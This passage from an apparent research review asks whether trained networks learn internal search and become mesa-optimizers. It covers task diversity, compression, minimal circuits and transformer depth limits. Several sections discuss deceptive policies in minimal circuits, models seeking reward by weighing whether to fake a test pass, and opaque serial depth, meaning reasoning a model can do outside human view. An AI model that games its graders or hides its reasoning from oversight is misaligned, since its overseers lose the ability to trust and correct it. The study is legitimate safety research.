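$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N},$$

which can never exceed $1/s$. With 200 instances and $s = 0.1$, the effective number is 9.6. Under the quadratic cost, the best network now does about 5 bits of search out of 1,047, where before it did 100 out of 100. Adding more instances would hardly change this, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ cannot rise above 10. So a large number of different-looking situations is weak evidence for search. What matters is how much performance is still missing once training has found the heuristics that work everywhere. In the mazes, that would be the reward the wall follower loses to dead ends.

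Instances are hard to count. For example, it is unclear whether $N$ is larger in an environment that keeps the same broad features while its details change at random, or in one that contains two very different families of closely similar cases. The paper suggests varying diversity at one level of description and holding the others fixed.

The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a searcher does not depend on $N$, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum version of the paper thought this plainly false, because a practical searcher needs domain knowledge to avoid redoing work that training has already done, and because special structure can make a hard search easy. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has no cycles. A coauthor replied that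 the effort only needs to be roughly independent of $N$, and suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require. The commenter strongly suspected the opposite, and the exchange ended without agreement.

Two further assumptions favor search. The model assumes that search contributes its full $x$ bits in every instance, but search works in a new situation only if the agent can identify its options, predict their results and judge how good those results would be. The model also identifies the best division of labor without showing that gradient descent would find it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search algorithm may do nothing useful until most of its parts are in place. If search requires a fixed 2,500 bits on top of $x^2$, for instance, the best $x$ stays at 0 until $N$ passes 100, then jumps to more than 50. Training in small steps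 could easily miss such a jump.

For these reasons, the toy model is best read as an argument that, other things being equal, task diversity should favor search when heuristics can't handle it. The model can't predict how much diversity a real network needs, though researchers have since measured such thresholds in meta-learning experiments.

### Whether heuristics are enough

Hubinger and colleagues cited chess, Go and shogi as games where tuning alone does not scale. The strongest programs of the time used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without such a search would plausibly have to learn something like one internally, given reasonable limits on computation.

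The same commenter disputed this, arguing that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned all three games by playing against itself, was probably very good even without its tree search. A larger network with more training would probably be better still. AlphaZero can also search using the exact rules of the game. The systems that played Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such simulator and didn't use AlphaZero's approach, and training seemed to have done most of the optimization in those systems. The author replied that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and that its policy network might already be doing some search internally.

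The commenter then claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, and that even if a network was found to be searching, a larger one trained the same way might not be. Another reader answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. It starts with a string of text. On each turn, a player adds an A or a B, and a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 turns the result into a new string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. In a one-player version, the starting string is random.

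SHA-256 is designed so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs, so a heuristic has no visible pattern to learn. The game therefore fits the toy model's assumption that instances are completely distinct. A player who guesses in the one-player version wins half the time. A program that can compute the function can try sequences until it finds a winning one, which takes two attempts on average.

The commenter accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic". The other reader proposed machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard without search. The commenter answered that people and meta-learned networks learn fairly well without search, at least if the word is defined strictly. A third contribution described a child playing logic puzzles. She began each new game by trial and error with a lot of backtracking,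 gradually recognized solutions earlier, and returned to trial and error when the puzzles changed.

The child's case seems the most informative because it suggests that the answer changes with experience. On a fixed set of tasks, heuristics can gradually replace search, but search remains useful as long as new kinds of task arrive faster than heuristics can form. "Realistic" tasks probably include both familiar and new kinds, which would explain why neither side could settle the question with an example.

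### Long horizons

A second argument is that longer horizons favor agents that plan at run time. Suppose the environment can respond to each action in three ways, and each sequence of responses leads to a different situation. A fixed policy then has to be ready for 243 situations after 5 steps, 59,049 after 10 and about 3.5 billion after 20. If each situation needs its own response, the toy model's $N$ grows exponentially with the horizon. Over 20 steps, an agent that plans at run time only has to deal with the 20 situations that actually occur.

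Looking ahead has the same problem, so that overstates the case for planning. If the agent has three actions of its own at every step, there are nine branches per step, and a complete plan for 20 steps would have to cover $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, branches. Planning helps only if the agent can ignore most branches or plan in larger steps. Prediction errors also build up. A model of the environment that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right 82% of the time, but 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

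Many long tasks have far fewer situations than possible sequences of actions. There are about a billion ways to make 15 moves in four directions, but a maze of 100 cells has only 100 positions, and a lookup table needs one row per position however long the route is. Training can also produce an estimate of how promising each situation is, like the value estimate AlphaGo uses. An agent that always steps to the neighboring cell with the highest value will act well over a long horizon while looking only one step ahead. So a long horizon favors planning mainly when situations rarely repeat and no simple estimate captures how promising they are.

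### Agents that must contain a world model

Planning requires a world model, some representation of what actions lead to. Two theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must have one, whatever their architecture or training.

The first comes from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It concerns agents that keep their regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, low across many changes to their environment. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella after looking at the clouds and a barometer. If someone jams the barometer, a robust agent must stop relying on it, and if someone changes how often clouds bring rain, the agent must adjust. To choose well under every such change, it has to distinguish what causes rain from what is merely correlated with it. Richens and Everitt proved that the causal model behind the task can be recovered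 from an optimal agent's choices under enough of these changes, and an approximate model from a nearly optimal agent's choices. The theorem covers decisions that don't alter the other variables that matter, as carrying an umbrella doesn't alter the weather, so it has little bearing on planning a sequence of actions.

The second theorem does concern sequences. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many goals, including some that take several steps. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another, from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher lets the agent choose between two goals, having the door open on at most $r$ of the next 100 pulls or having it open on more than $r$. A competent agent chooses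 the second goal when $r$ is 50 and the first when $r$ is 90. It switches when $r$ is near 70, which reveals the probability. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

By contrast, a companion result shows that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned the transition probabilities. If one lever opens the door 70% of the time and another 60%, the agent only has to know which is better, and it would choose the same lever if the figures were 99% and 2%. This contrast is the strongest formal support for the idea that planning horizon affects what a network must learn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state.

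A system can have a world model without performing search. The proof relies on the agent's choices, so it also applies to an enormous lookup table with a correct entry for every goal and situation. A researcher could extract the lever's 70% from such a table, even though the table never makes predictions or compares plans. Richens and Everitt write that a causal model "can be used to find policies" for any given objective, which leaves open whether the agent uses it that way. The term "world model" is also very broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models, and a system can predict the next frame of a video without choosing any action.

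The theorems do suggest that search may be easier to learn than it looks. A searcher must be able to predict consequences, propose candidates and score them. If a general agent must learn to predict consequences for other reasons, training has less left to build, and $f(x)$ in the toy model falls. But the theorems give no reason to think that training will go on to build the ability to propose and score candidates.

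### Sparse reward

A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely, for example only when an agent reaches the exit of a maze. Until then, the agent gets no external feedback on whether its last move was good. It could do better with an internal measure of progress, such as the number of steps left on its map, because it could judge each option immediately. By this argument, sparse reward favors networks that have their own criterion of success, and having such a criterion is a step toward having a mesa-objective.

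An internal measure does not by itself make an agent a mesa-optimizer, since the agent can use it as a thermostat uses its thermometer, without comparing plans. When reward is sparse, programmers can also supply faster feedback themselves. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a separate value function that scores each move during training, which may make an internal measure less useful to the policy.

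The opposing argument is that sparse reward makes search harder to learn. If only one sequence of 15 moves reaches the exit, an agent that moves at random finds it about once in a billion attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. A partly learned search algorithm that gets the agent most of the way also scores zero, whereas a reward for each step of progress would reinforce it.

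*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this limit with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is reproductive success, or here, how strongly training reinforces an output. The experimenters labeled each pairing of a prompt and an action as showing a trait or not, and varied how common the trait was and how closely it went with the quality that earned reward. Traits that went with reward spread, traits that went against it declined, and the equation tracked both closely. If no output showed the trait, its covariance with reward was zero and its level could not change, however useful it would have been. These traits were labels that the experimenters had assigned, so the result concerns selection in general and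 not search in particular.

Sparse reward also slows learning in *The RL Perceptron*, a mathematical model of policy learning simple enough to solve exactly, and the delay affects heuristics as well as search. The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about which network would do best and the second is about which one training can reach. Which argument matters more probably depends on the network that training starts from. A network with random weights almost never plans usefully, so sparse reward has nothing to reinforce. If a language model already sometimes writes out a plan before it answers, even a rare reward can make it do so more often.

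### Predicting people

A network might also develop search before any reinforcement learning, by learning to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues argue that humans often act as optimizers, so predicting them involves reasoning about optimization, and a network that can do this could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. The argument also applies to tasks that aren't explicitly about people, because a model of people helps to predict any data that people produced, including most of the text that language models learn from.

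One commenter pointed out that this conflates two possibilities. A network might contain a model of human decision-making that it uses as a source of information, as a chess player imagines what the opponent will do. Or the network might itself come to reason as a human does, including having goals, because that is a good way to produce human-like output. The network is clearly a mesa-optimizer only in the second case. Another commenter objected that in the first case the network contains an optimizer without being one. An author replied that if the machinery is entirely internal, the network can use it in either way.

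A network's ability to reuse the machinery doesn't mean that training would favor doing so. If a network trained to predict weak chess players' moves uses search, it has to find the move a weak player would make, and training would penalize it for choosing a better one. Predicting people also doesn't always require search. A network doesn't have to simulate drivers' deliberation to learn that they stop at red lights. The argument is strongest where people solve new problems in ways that can't be predicted by simpler means, and a commenter who defended it conceded that it was speculative.

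### Strategies that work across environments

Recent work on reinforcement learning also considers diversity, but it examines how traits spread during training rather than which network would be best. The forum post *Physics of RL* examines when training produces reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting on that reasoning. In Meinke's example, a model considers writing code that fakes a pass on its tests, predicts that a grader would catch it, and decides against it. This is close to search because the model judges an option by its predicted result. But a model could also seek reward by following a simple rule, such as writing in whatever style graders prefer.

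The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking, with probability $p$, and those that rely on skills local to the environment. If the two kinds earn average rewards $s_r$ and $s_l$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_l.$$

When $s_r$ is higher, training raises $p$. But $p$ starts very small, and each skill improves faster the more the model uses it. In a single environment, the model almost always practices the local skill, so that skill may catch up before reward-seeking spreads.

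The post's hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a fixed amount of training is divided equally among 100 environments. A local skill that never transfers gets 1% of the training. If reward-seeking carries over at half strength from each environment to every other, it gets the equivalent of $1\% + 99 \times 0.5\% = 50.5\%$. The local skill's share is diluted in the same way as the tuning in the 2019 model, which is divided by $N$. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking prevailed once the number of environments passed a critical value, which was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at one skill never helps the other. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also uses a toy model to study how a model's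 starting tendencies affect the outcome of training, including a rich-get-richer effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) puts such arguments into a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers can use it to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and so test explanations that had mostly been qualitative. The paper also reports experiments that check the framework on several models and training pipelines.

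The argument in *Physics of RL* should also apply to search, which is useful in many environments if the agent can predict what its actions will do. It also applies to any other widely useful skill, such as arithmetic, which a commenter on the post gave as an example of a skill that transfers well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favor general methods over local ones, but whether the general method is a search or a broad heuristic depends on what else the network could have learned.

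Evidence from trained language models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and taught them that the model's grader favored one thing while another authority, such as users or the law, favored something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared stages of training, so neither tests whether more diverse training favors reward-seeking. To test this, *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, how much reward-seeking helps and how well it transfers. Researchers would then train these models on different subsets of environments.

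## Theoretical arguments about compression and simplicity

Diverse tasks might favor search, and so might a training bias toward compact networks. A search procedure can take far fewer bits to write down than the behavior it produces, so training with this bias might produce a searcher even on a narrow task.

The description length of a policy is the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program can include an interpreter for the other language. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description length of $k$ bits or less, so a short predictor that fits a lot of data probably doesn't fit it by luck.

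Hubinger and colleagues argued that when a task demands a very complex policy, training's general preference for simple policies creates pressure to compress it. They described a mesa-optimizer as "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing". For example, tree search guided by heuristics is a fairly short procedure that plays well from any chess position. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise gains nothing from compression because there is no pattern to exploit.

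### Routes and path finders

Their simplest example is a single long maze. Suppose the route passes $k$ junctions, with two ways to go at each. Writing the route down takes one bit per junction, or $k$ bits. A search program that finds a path through any maze takes a fixed number of bits, $c$. If $c$ is 2,000, or 250 characters of code, the search program is shorter than the written route once the route has more than 2,000 junctions. A process that selected for short programs would then produce a general search program after seeing only one maze. With $m$ mazes of $k$ junctions each, the search program is shorter when $mk > c$. For routes of 10 junctions, that takes more than 200 mazes.

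This comparison assumes that the agent receives the map as an input. If the agent also had to store the map, and the turns followed no pattern, the map and the path finder together would take at least as many bits as the route.

The comparison also leaves out heuristics. The wall-following rule is general too, and its program is probably shorter than a path finder. In mazes without loops, where any route to the exit will do, selecting for short programs would therefore produce a wall follower. If the agent has to take the shortest route, a wall follower needs corrections. The minimum description length principle counts both parts. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the total as

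$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data given that hypothesis. Suppose the wall follower takes 300 bits and needs 5 bits of corrections per maze. Its total is $300 + 5m$, so the path finder becomes shorter only after 340 mazes. A heuristic that needed no corrections would stay ahead forever. Pressure toward short descriptions therefore favors general rules over memorized answers, and it favors search only where no shorter rule does nearly as well.

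### Charging for run time

A path-finding program is short but slow to run. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing run time disfavors them because it favors working out heuristics during training.

How much a time penalty matters depends on how it works. Suppose following a stored route of 10 turns takes 10 operations and finding the route takes 400, and each operation costs $\lambda$ bits. If the charge covers the time for one typical maze, search wins when

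$$10m > 2{,}000 + 390\lambda.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this happens after 239 mazes and at $\lambda = 10$ after 590, so the penalty only delays the switch to search. If the agent pays again for every maze it solves, the condition becomes

$$m\,(10 - 390\lambda) > 2{,}000.$$

Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.026, the bracketed term is negative and no number of mazes is enough. A penalty equal to the logarithm of the run time hardly matters, since $\log_2(400/10)$ is only 5.3 bits.

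### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. A program can run the same line a million times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so selecting for small circuits penalizes computation.

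In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, the older term for a learned optimizer. The daemon he described is an agent with its own goals that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive, and it may stop predicting well when conditions change. Christiano was fairly convinced that such agents are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs and ignores how long they run. But he suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid them, because a smaller circuit could predict well without first reasoning about why it should.

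The natural way to prove this would be to show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit. Christiano pointed out that a daemon's computation might be cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

Hubinger and colleagues also made a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. This is harder to believe, because Christiano's shortcut relies on the answer to "should I predict well?" always being yes, whereas the way out of a maze depends on the map. There are $2^{100}$ ways to fill 100 cells with walls and open floor, far too many to list in a table. But a circuit can imitate breadth-first search, starting from the exit. In each round, it marks a cell if the cell is open and either it or one of its four neighbors is already marked.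 That takes five gates per cell, so 100 rounds take 50,000 gates, plus a few more to choose a step. The smallest circuit can't be larger than this, so it can't be a table, but it might use a cleverer method that wouldn't count as search.

Penalizing depth alone can give the opposite result. A circuit can compare its input with all $2^{100}$ stored maps at once and combine the results in a little over 100 layers of gates, while the marking circuit needs about 400, so the penalty would favor the far larger table over this particular search.

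Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that even Christiano's narrower hope fails. The argument starts with a large set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least $B$ on these tasks is a learning algorithm, $\pi_{\text{learn}}$, which searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it. A lookup table would probably be smaller if there were only a few tasks, but it grows with every new task and the learning algorithm does not. Hubinger also assumes that on one task, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the learning algorithm finds a deceptive policy.

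The construction then merges all $n$ tasks into a single task, $T^*$. Each episode of $T^*$ picks one of the original tasks at random and proceeds exactly as that task would. A policy's expected score on $T^*$ is therefore its average score on the set:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{T_i}(\pi).$$

A circuit reaches $B$ on $T^*$ exactly when it reaches $B$ on average across the original tasks, so the smallest such circuit is still $\pi_{\text{learn}}$. Whenever an episode's task is $T_{\text{bad}}$, this circuit finds a deceptive policy and runs it. The circuit is as small as possible, but it doesn't select policies for being small, so they don't gain whatever safety smallness might provide.

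One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use anything specific to deception, or even the assumption that the circuit searches. It proves only that merging the tasks leaves the smallest circuit unchanged, and the rest of the argument depends on its assumptions. Another commenter asked why the fastest circuit would learn a policy at all when it could have the right one built in for each task. Hubinger answered with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, arguing that something like gradient descent would be hard to beat on a large enough set of such functions. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would do worse on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do best. This disagreement matters for the broader conjecture because Hubinger's construction assumes that a smallest circuit can perform search, so it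 can't refute the claim that none does.

Vanessa Kosoy later proposed a counterexample in which the search comes from the data. Someone plays a series of games and trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. If the opponent searches for its moves, the smallest accurate circuit plausibly has to reproduce that search, so it contains an adversary. One could object that the training asked for an adversary and got one. Kosoy therefore adds that the later games will differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. Let $r(s)$ be the player's best reply to a strategy $s$, and let $U(a, b)$ be the opponent's score when it plays $a$ against $b$. During training, the opponent imitates an agent that chooses

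$$s^* = \arg\max_s \max_a U(a, r(s)),$$

the strategy whose best reply is easiest to beat. The player predicts $s^*$ correctly, replies with $r(s^*)$ and wins. But the circuit now contains a search for strategies that lure the player into a vulnerable reply. In the later games it keeps predicting such strategies, the opponent plays something else, and the player loses.

Demski had assumed that a minimal circuit would store the results of the opponent's search in compressed form rather than repeat the search. Kosoy replied that a circuit with on the order of $t^2$ gates can simulate any program that runs for $t$ steps. For a 40-bit input, a full table of answers has about $10^{12}$ entries, while a search of 64,000 steps needs roughly 4 billion gates. Storing the answers becomes competitive in size only when the search takes exponentially long.

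Hubinger's construction relies on a task on which learning goes wrong, and Kosoy's relies on a hostile opponent, so both leave open whether selecting for small circuits can cause deception or merely fails to prevent it. A third example comes closer to showing that the selection itself is the cause. A circuit has to predict what Christiano would say after $n$ steps of thought, for any $n$ up to $k$. It can chain together $k$ one-step simulators, but then it needs extra gates to pick out the $n$th output. A circuit that always returns the last output is smaller. If Christiano has resolved never to use the extra steps to change an answer on any input that might appear in training, the smaller circuit fits the training data perfectly. On other inputs, the simulated Christiano is free to use the extra steps to change his answer.

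### What gradient descent treats as simple

These arguments concern an idealized process that considers every program or circuit and keeps the smallest. If length were the only criterion, such a process would sometimes select a program that performs search, and adding a penalty for computation would not reliably prevent this. Gradient descent instead adjusts one network in small steps, so the arguments apply to it only if short programs correspond to networks that it tends to reach.

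Neural networks favor simple functions in some sense. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias as a tendency to favor simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. It notes that larger networks often show this bias and that researchers have not fully explained it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor is simple under some description language. The claim that networks favor simple functions therefore means little unless it specifies the language.

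Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, shows how much a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A very short program can compute parity by flipping a switch at every 1. But *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) found that networks with random weights favor functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer, and parity splits the inputs evenly. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks learn a function's terms in order of degree, the number of inputs multiplied together in a term. If the bits are written as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of 20 bits is a single term of degree 20, so these networks would learn it last. Search may be hard to learn for a similar reason, since one new wall in a maze can change the best first step in a way that depends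 on many other cells.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether a better training objective would solve this problem. They gave a transformer an objective that approximates description length and set its weights by hand to compute parity. This network had a description length of about 870 bits and was right on all the test sequences outside the training range. Training from random weights on the same objective produced a network of about 2.8 million bits, which fit the training data perfectly but was right on only 60% of the sequences outside that range. The optimizer therefore failed to find the short program, even though that program scored far better on the objective than the network it did find.

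Abudy and colleagues took small recurrent networks that already modeled simple formal languages perfectly, such as strings of matched parentheses, and continued to train them. Gradient descent moved the networks away from the perfect solutions and made them worse on test data, both without a penalty and with the standard penalties on the size of the weights. They couldn't use gradient descent with a penalty on description length, so they tested that with a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. On matched parentheses, the description-length penalty kept the network at 113 bits, while a penalty on squared weights let it grow to 1,140. Small weights can take many bits to write down. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 compared with 1/10).

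Theory gives a closer link between small weights and short programs if the weights have limited precision and the network can repeat its layers. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block over and over, with weights that are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For a function $f$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the smallest possible weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights, satisfies

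$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$ grows. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights at each update, should therefore favor short programs if training finds the best possible network. The theorem doesn't cover how training gets there. Musat also found that drawing the weights at random doesn't produce the same preference in any straightforward way. As the networks grow, either almost none have a small norm or almost none output anything.

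A looped network can run a short program for as long as necessary, so this measure doesn't account for run time. Ordinary networks seem to be different. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds to its input, as in a transformer. Jacot proved that, for functions that require large circuits to approximate accurately, minimizing a certain norm of the weights nearly minimizes circuit size. The guarantee allows up to the square of the optimal size, however, so a task that needs 10,000 gates might get 100 million. Jacot has not proved that gradient descent reaches the minimum norm.

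If ordinary training behaves roughly like this, the compression argument for search is weaker. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs mainly when the run time is much longer than the program. Path finding is such a case, because a program contains the marking rule once, while the circuit for the 100-cell maze contains 10,000 copies of it. A path finder that is short as a program can therefore still be complex as a network without loops.

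A large collection of heuristics may also use very little of a large network's capacity. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Programmers usually fix the number of weights before training, so heuristics can occupy spare weights without making the network bigger. A million heuristics of 1,000 bits each would take up about 6% of a network with a billion 16-bit weights. Hubinger and colleagues expected limited capacity to force networks to compress their policies, but this pressure weakens as networks become larger than their tasks require. Training also sets the weights directly, whereas evolution has to specify a brain through a small genome.

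The forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* disputes the compression argument on the grounds that search uses compute inefficiently. An ordinary network always runs all its layers, so training doesn't reward it for finishing early. But any layers it uses to compare candidates can't also compute better heuristics.

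## Complexity results on how much search fits in one forward pass

How much search a transformer can do in its fixed number of layers depends on whether it can examine the candidates in parallel or must examine them one at a time.

### Parallel and serial search

Suppose each side in a chess game always has 35 legal moves. A search four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, reaches $35^4 = 1{,}500{,}625$ positions. A network could in principle evaluate them all at once, because no evaluation depends on another. It would then work backward through the four moves, taking the best option for whichever side is to move. Finding the best of 35 options by comparing them in pairs takes 6 rounds, so the four moves take 24 rounds. Searching one move deeper adds only 6 rounds but multiplies the number of positions by 35.

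An exhaustive search like this needs little serial depth but a very wide network. If each position takes 64 numbers, one per square, the network has to hold 96 million numbers at once. A transformer that reads 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and has 4,000 activations for each holds only 4 million per layer.

A selective search, like AlphaGo's, examines far fewer positions than an exhaustive one because it uses earlier results to decide where to look next. But steps that depend on earlier results have to run in sequence. If proposing and judging one candidate takes four layers, an 80-layer network can evaluate 20 candidates in sequence in one forward pass.

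### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study this limit by letting the input grow while the network's depth stays fixed. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in the input length $n$. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which can take any number of inputs, and the majority gates let them count. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

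*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists problems that such transformers probably can't solve at every input length. One is simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, which updates a small memory after each symbol it reads. Another is directed connectivity, which means deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one node to another. The path finder in the maze faces a similar problem, with cells as nodes. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰, but they do if TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes, which is a standard conjecture.

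The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer might still solve every maze up to some size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how that size depends on depth. Their construction starts by recording which nodes are one step apart. In each round it looks for a midpoint that links two nodes, which doubles the distance covered, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Seven rounds are enough for a maze of 100 cells, where breadth-first marking might need 99. For $n$ nodes, the transformer needs

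$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But the shortcut costs width, because each round checks every combination of start, midpoint and end. That is a million combinations for 100 cells and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion nodes, so the 80-layer figure is only a statement about depth.

Extra width can't replace the extra depth, if the conjecture holds. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of $n$. They also trained transformers to track permutations. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and after each one the network has to give the combined rearrangement so far. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and measured the length $n$ up to which accuracy stayed at 95% or more.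 The depth required was close to

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so doubling the length took about five more layers. In six-layer networks, doubling the width extended the length by only about seven items.

Research on parallel computing also supports the claim that connectivity needs logarithmic depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to groups of machines that exchange messages in rounds. All known methods for connectivity in sparse graphs appear to need a number of rounds that grows with $\log n$, but this too is a conjecture.

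Some planning problems are probably harder than connectivity. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, where each action can lead to several states with known probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass.

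### What written steps add

When a language model writes an intermediate step, it reads that step back in and runs all its layers again. Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, therefore adds serial depth. For example, a model can simulate a finite-state machine on an input of length $n$ by writing down the machine's state after every symbol, which takes about $n$ steps. The two papers by Merrill and Sabharwal give the following results.

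| Transformer | What is proved | What follows if standard conjectures hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, no written steps | Solves only problems in TC⁰ | Can't decide connectivity or simulate every finite-state machine |
| Depth proportional to $\log n$ | Decides connectivity and simulates any finite-state machine | Can't solve linear equations in general |
| About $\log n$ written steps | Solves only problems in TC⁰ | Can't decide connectivity |
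| About $n$ written steps | Simulates any finite-state machine | Does more than it could without the steps |
| A number of steps bounded by a power of $n$ | Solves exactly the problems that a computer can solve in such a time | Solves linear equations, which logarithmic depth can't |

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, assuming an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how the network normalizes its activations. A transformer with no limit on the number of steps it writes out can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

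### Recurrence, loops and memory

Other designs add serial depth without written text. A recurrent network passes activations from one time step to the next, so a maze agent could continue an unfinished search by marking a few more cells with each move. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. In latent reasoning, a language model feeds a list of activations back into itself instead of a word. A model with an external memory can store activations and resume the computation in a later session.

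Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this ability to save and recall information, which they called statefulness, favors mesa-optimizers. A network that must finish computing when it gives its output is under an implicit penalty on run time, which they expected to disfavor search. Storing intermediate results weakens this penalty by giving the network more time. They mentioned recurrent networks as a simple case, but considered an architecture that keeps its state from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical" at the time. Researchers have since looked for planning in a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban.

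The argument is convincing about feasibility, since a long selective search needs somewhere to keep its results. But memory improves heuristics as well. A wall follower that remembered which cells it had visited could detect that it was circling a block of wall and turn the other way, without comparing any routes. Whether statefulness favors search therefore depends on how much search would improve on heuristics that also have memory.

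### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3 because they can be added in pairs. Their hand-calculated upper bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

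More parameters do not always mean more depth. The team's automatic calculator gave a depth of 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter test design that uses a small part of its network for each token. That design also had just 28 layers and a short input.

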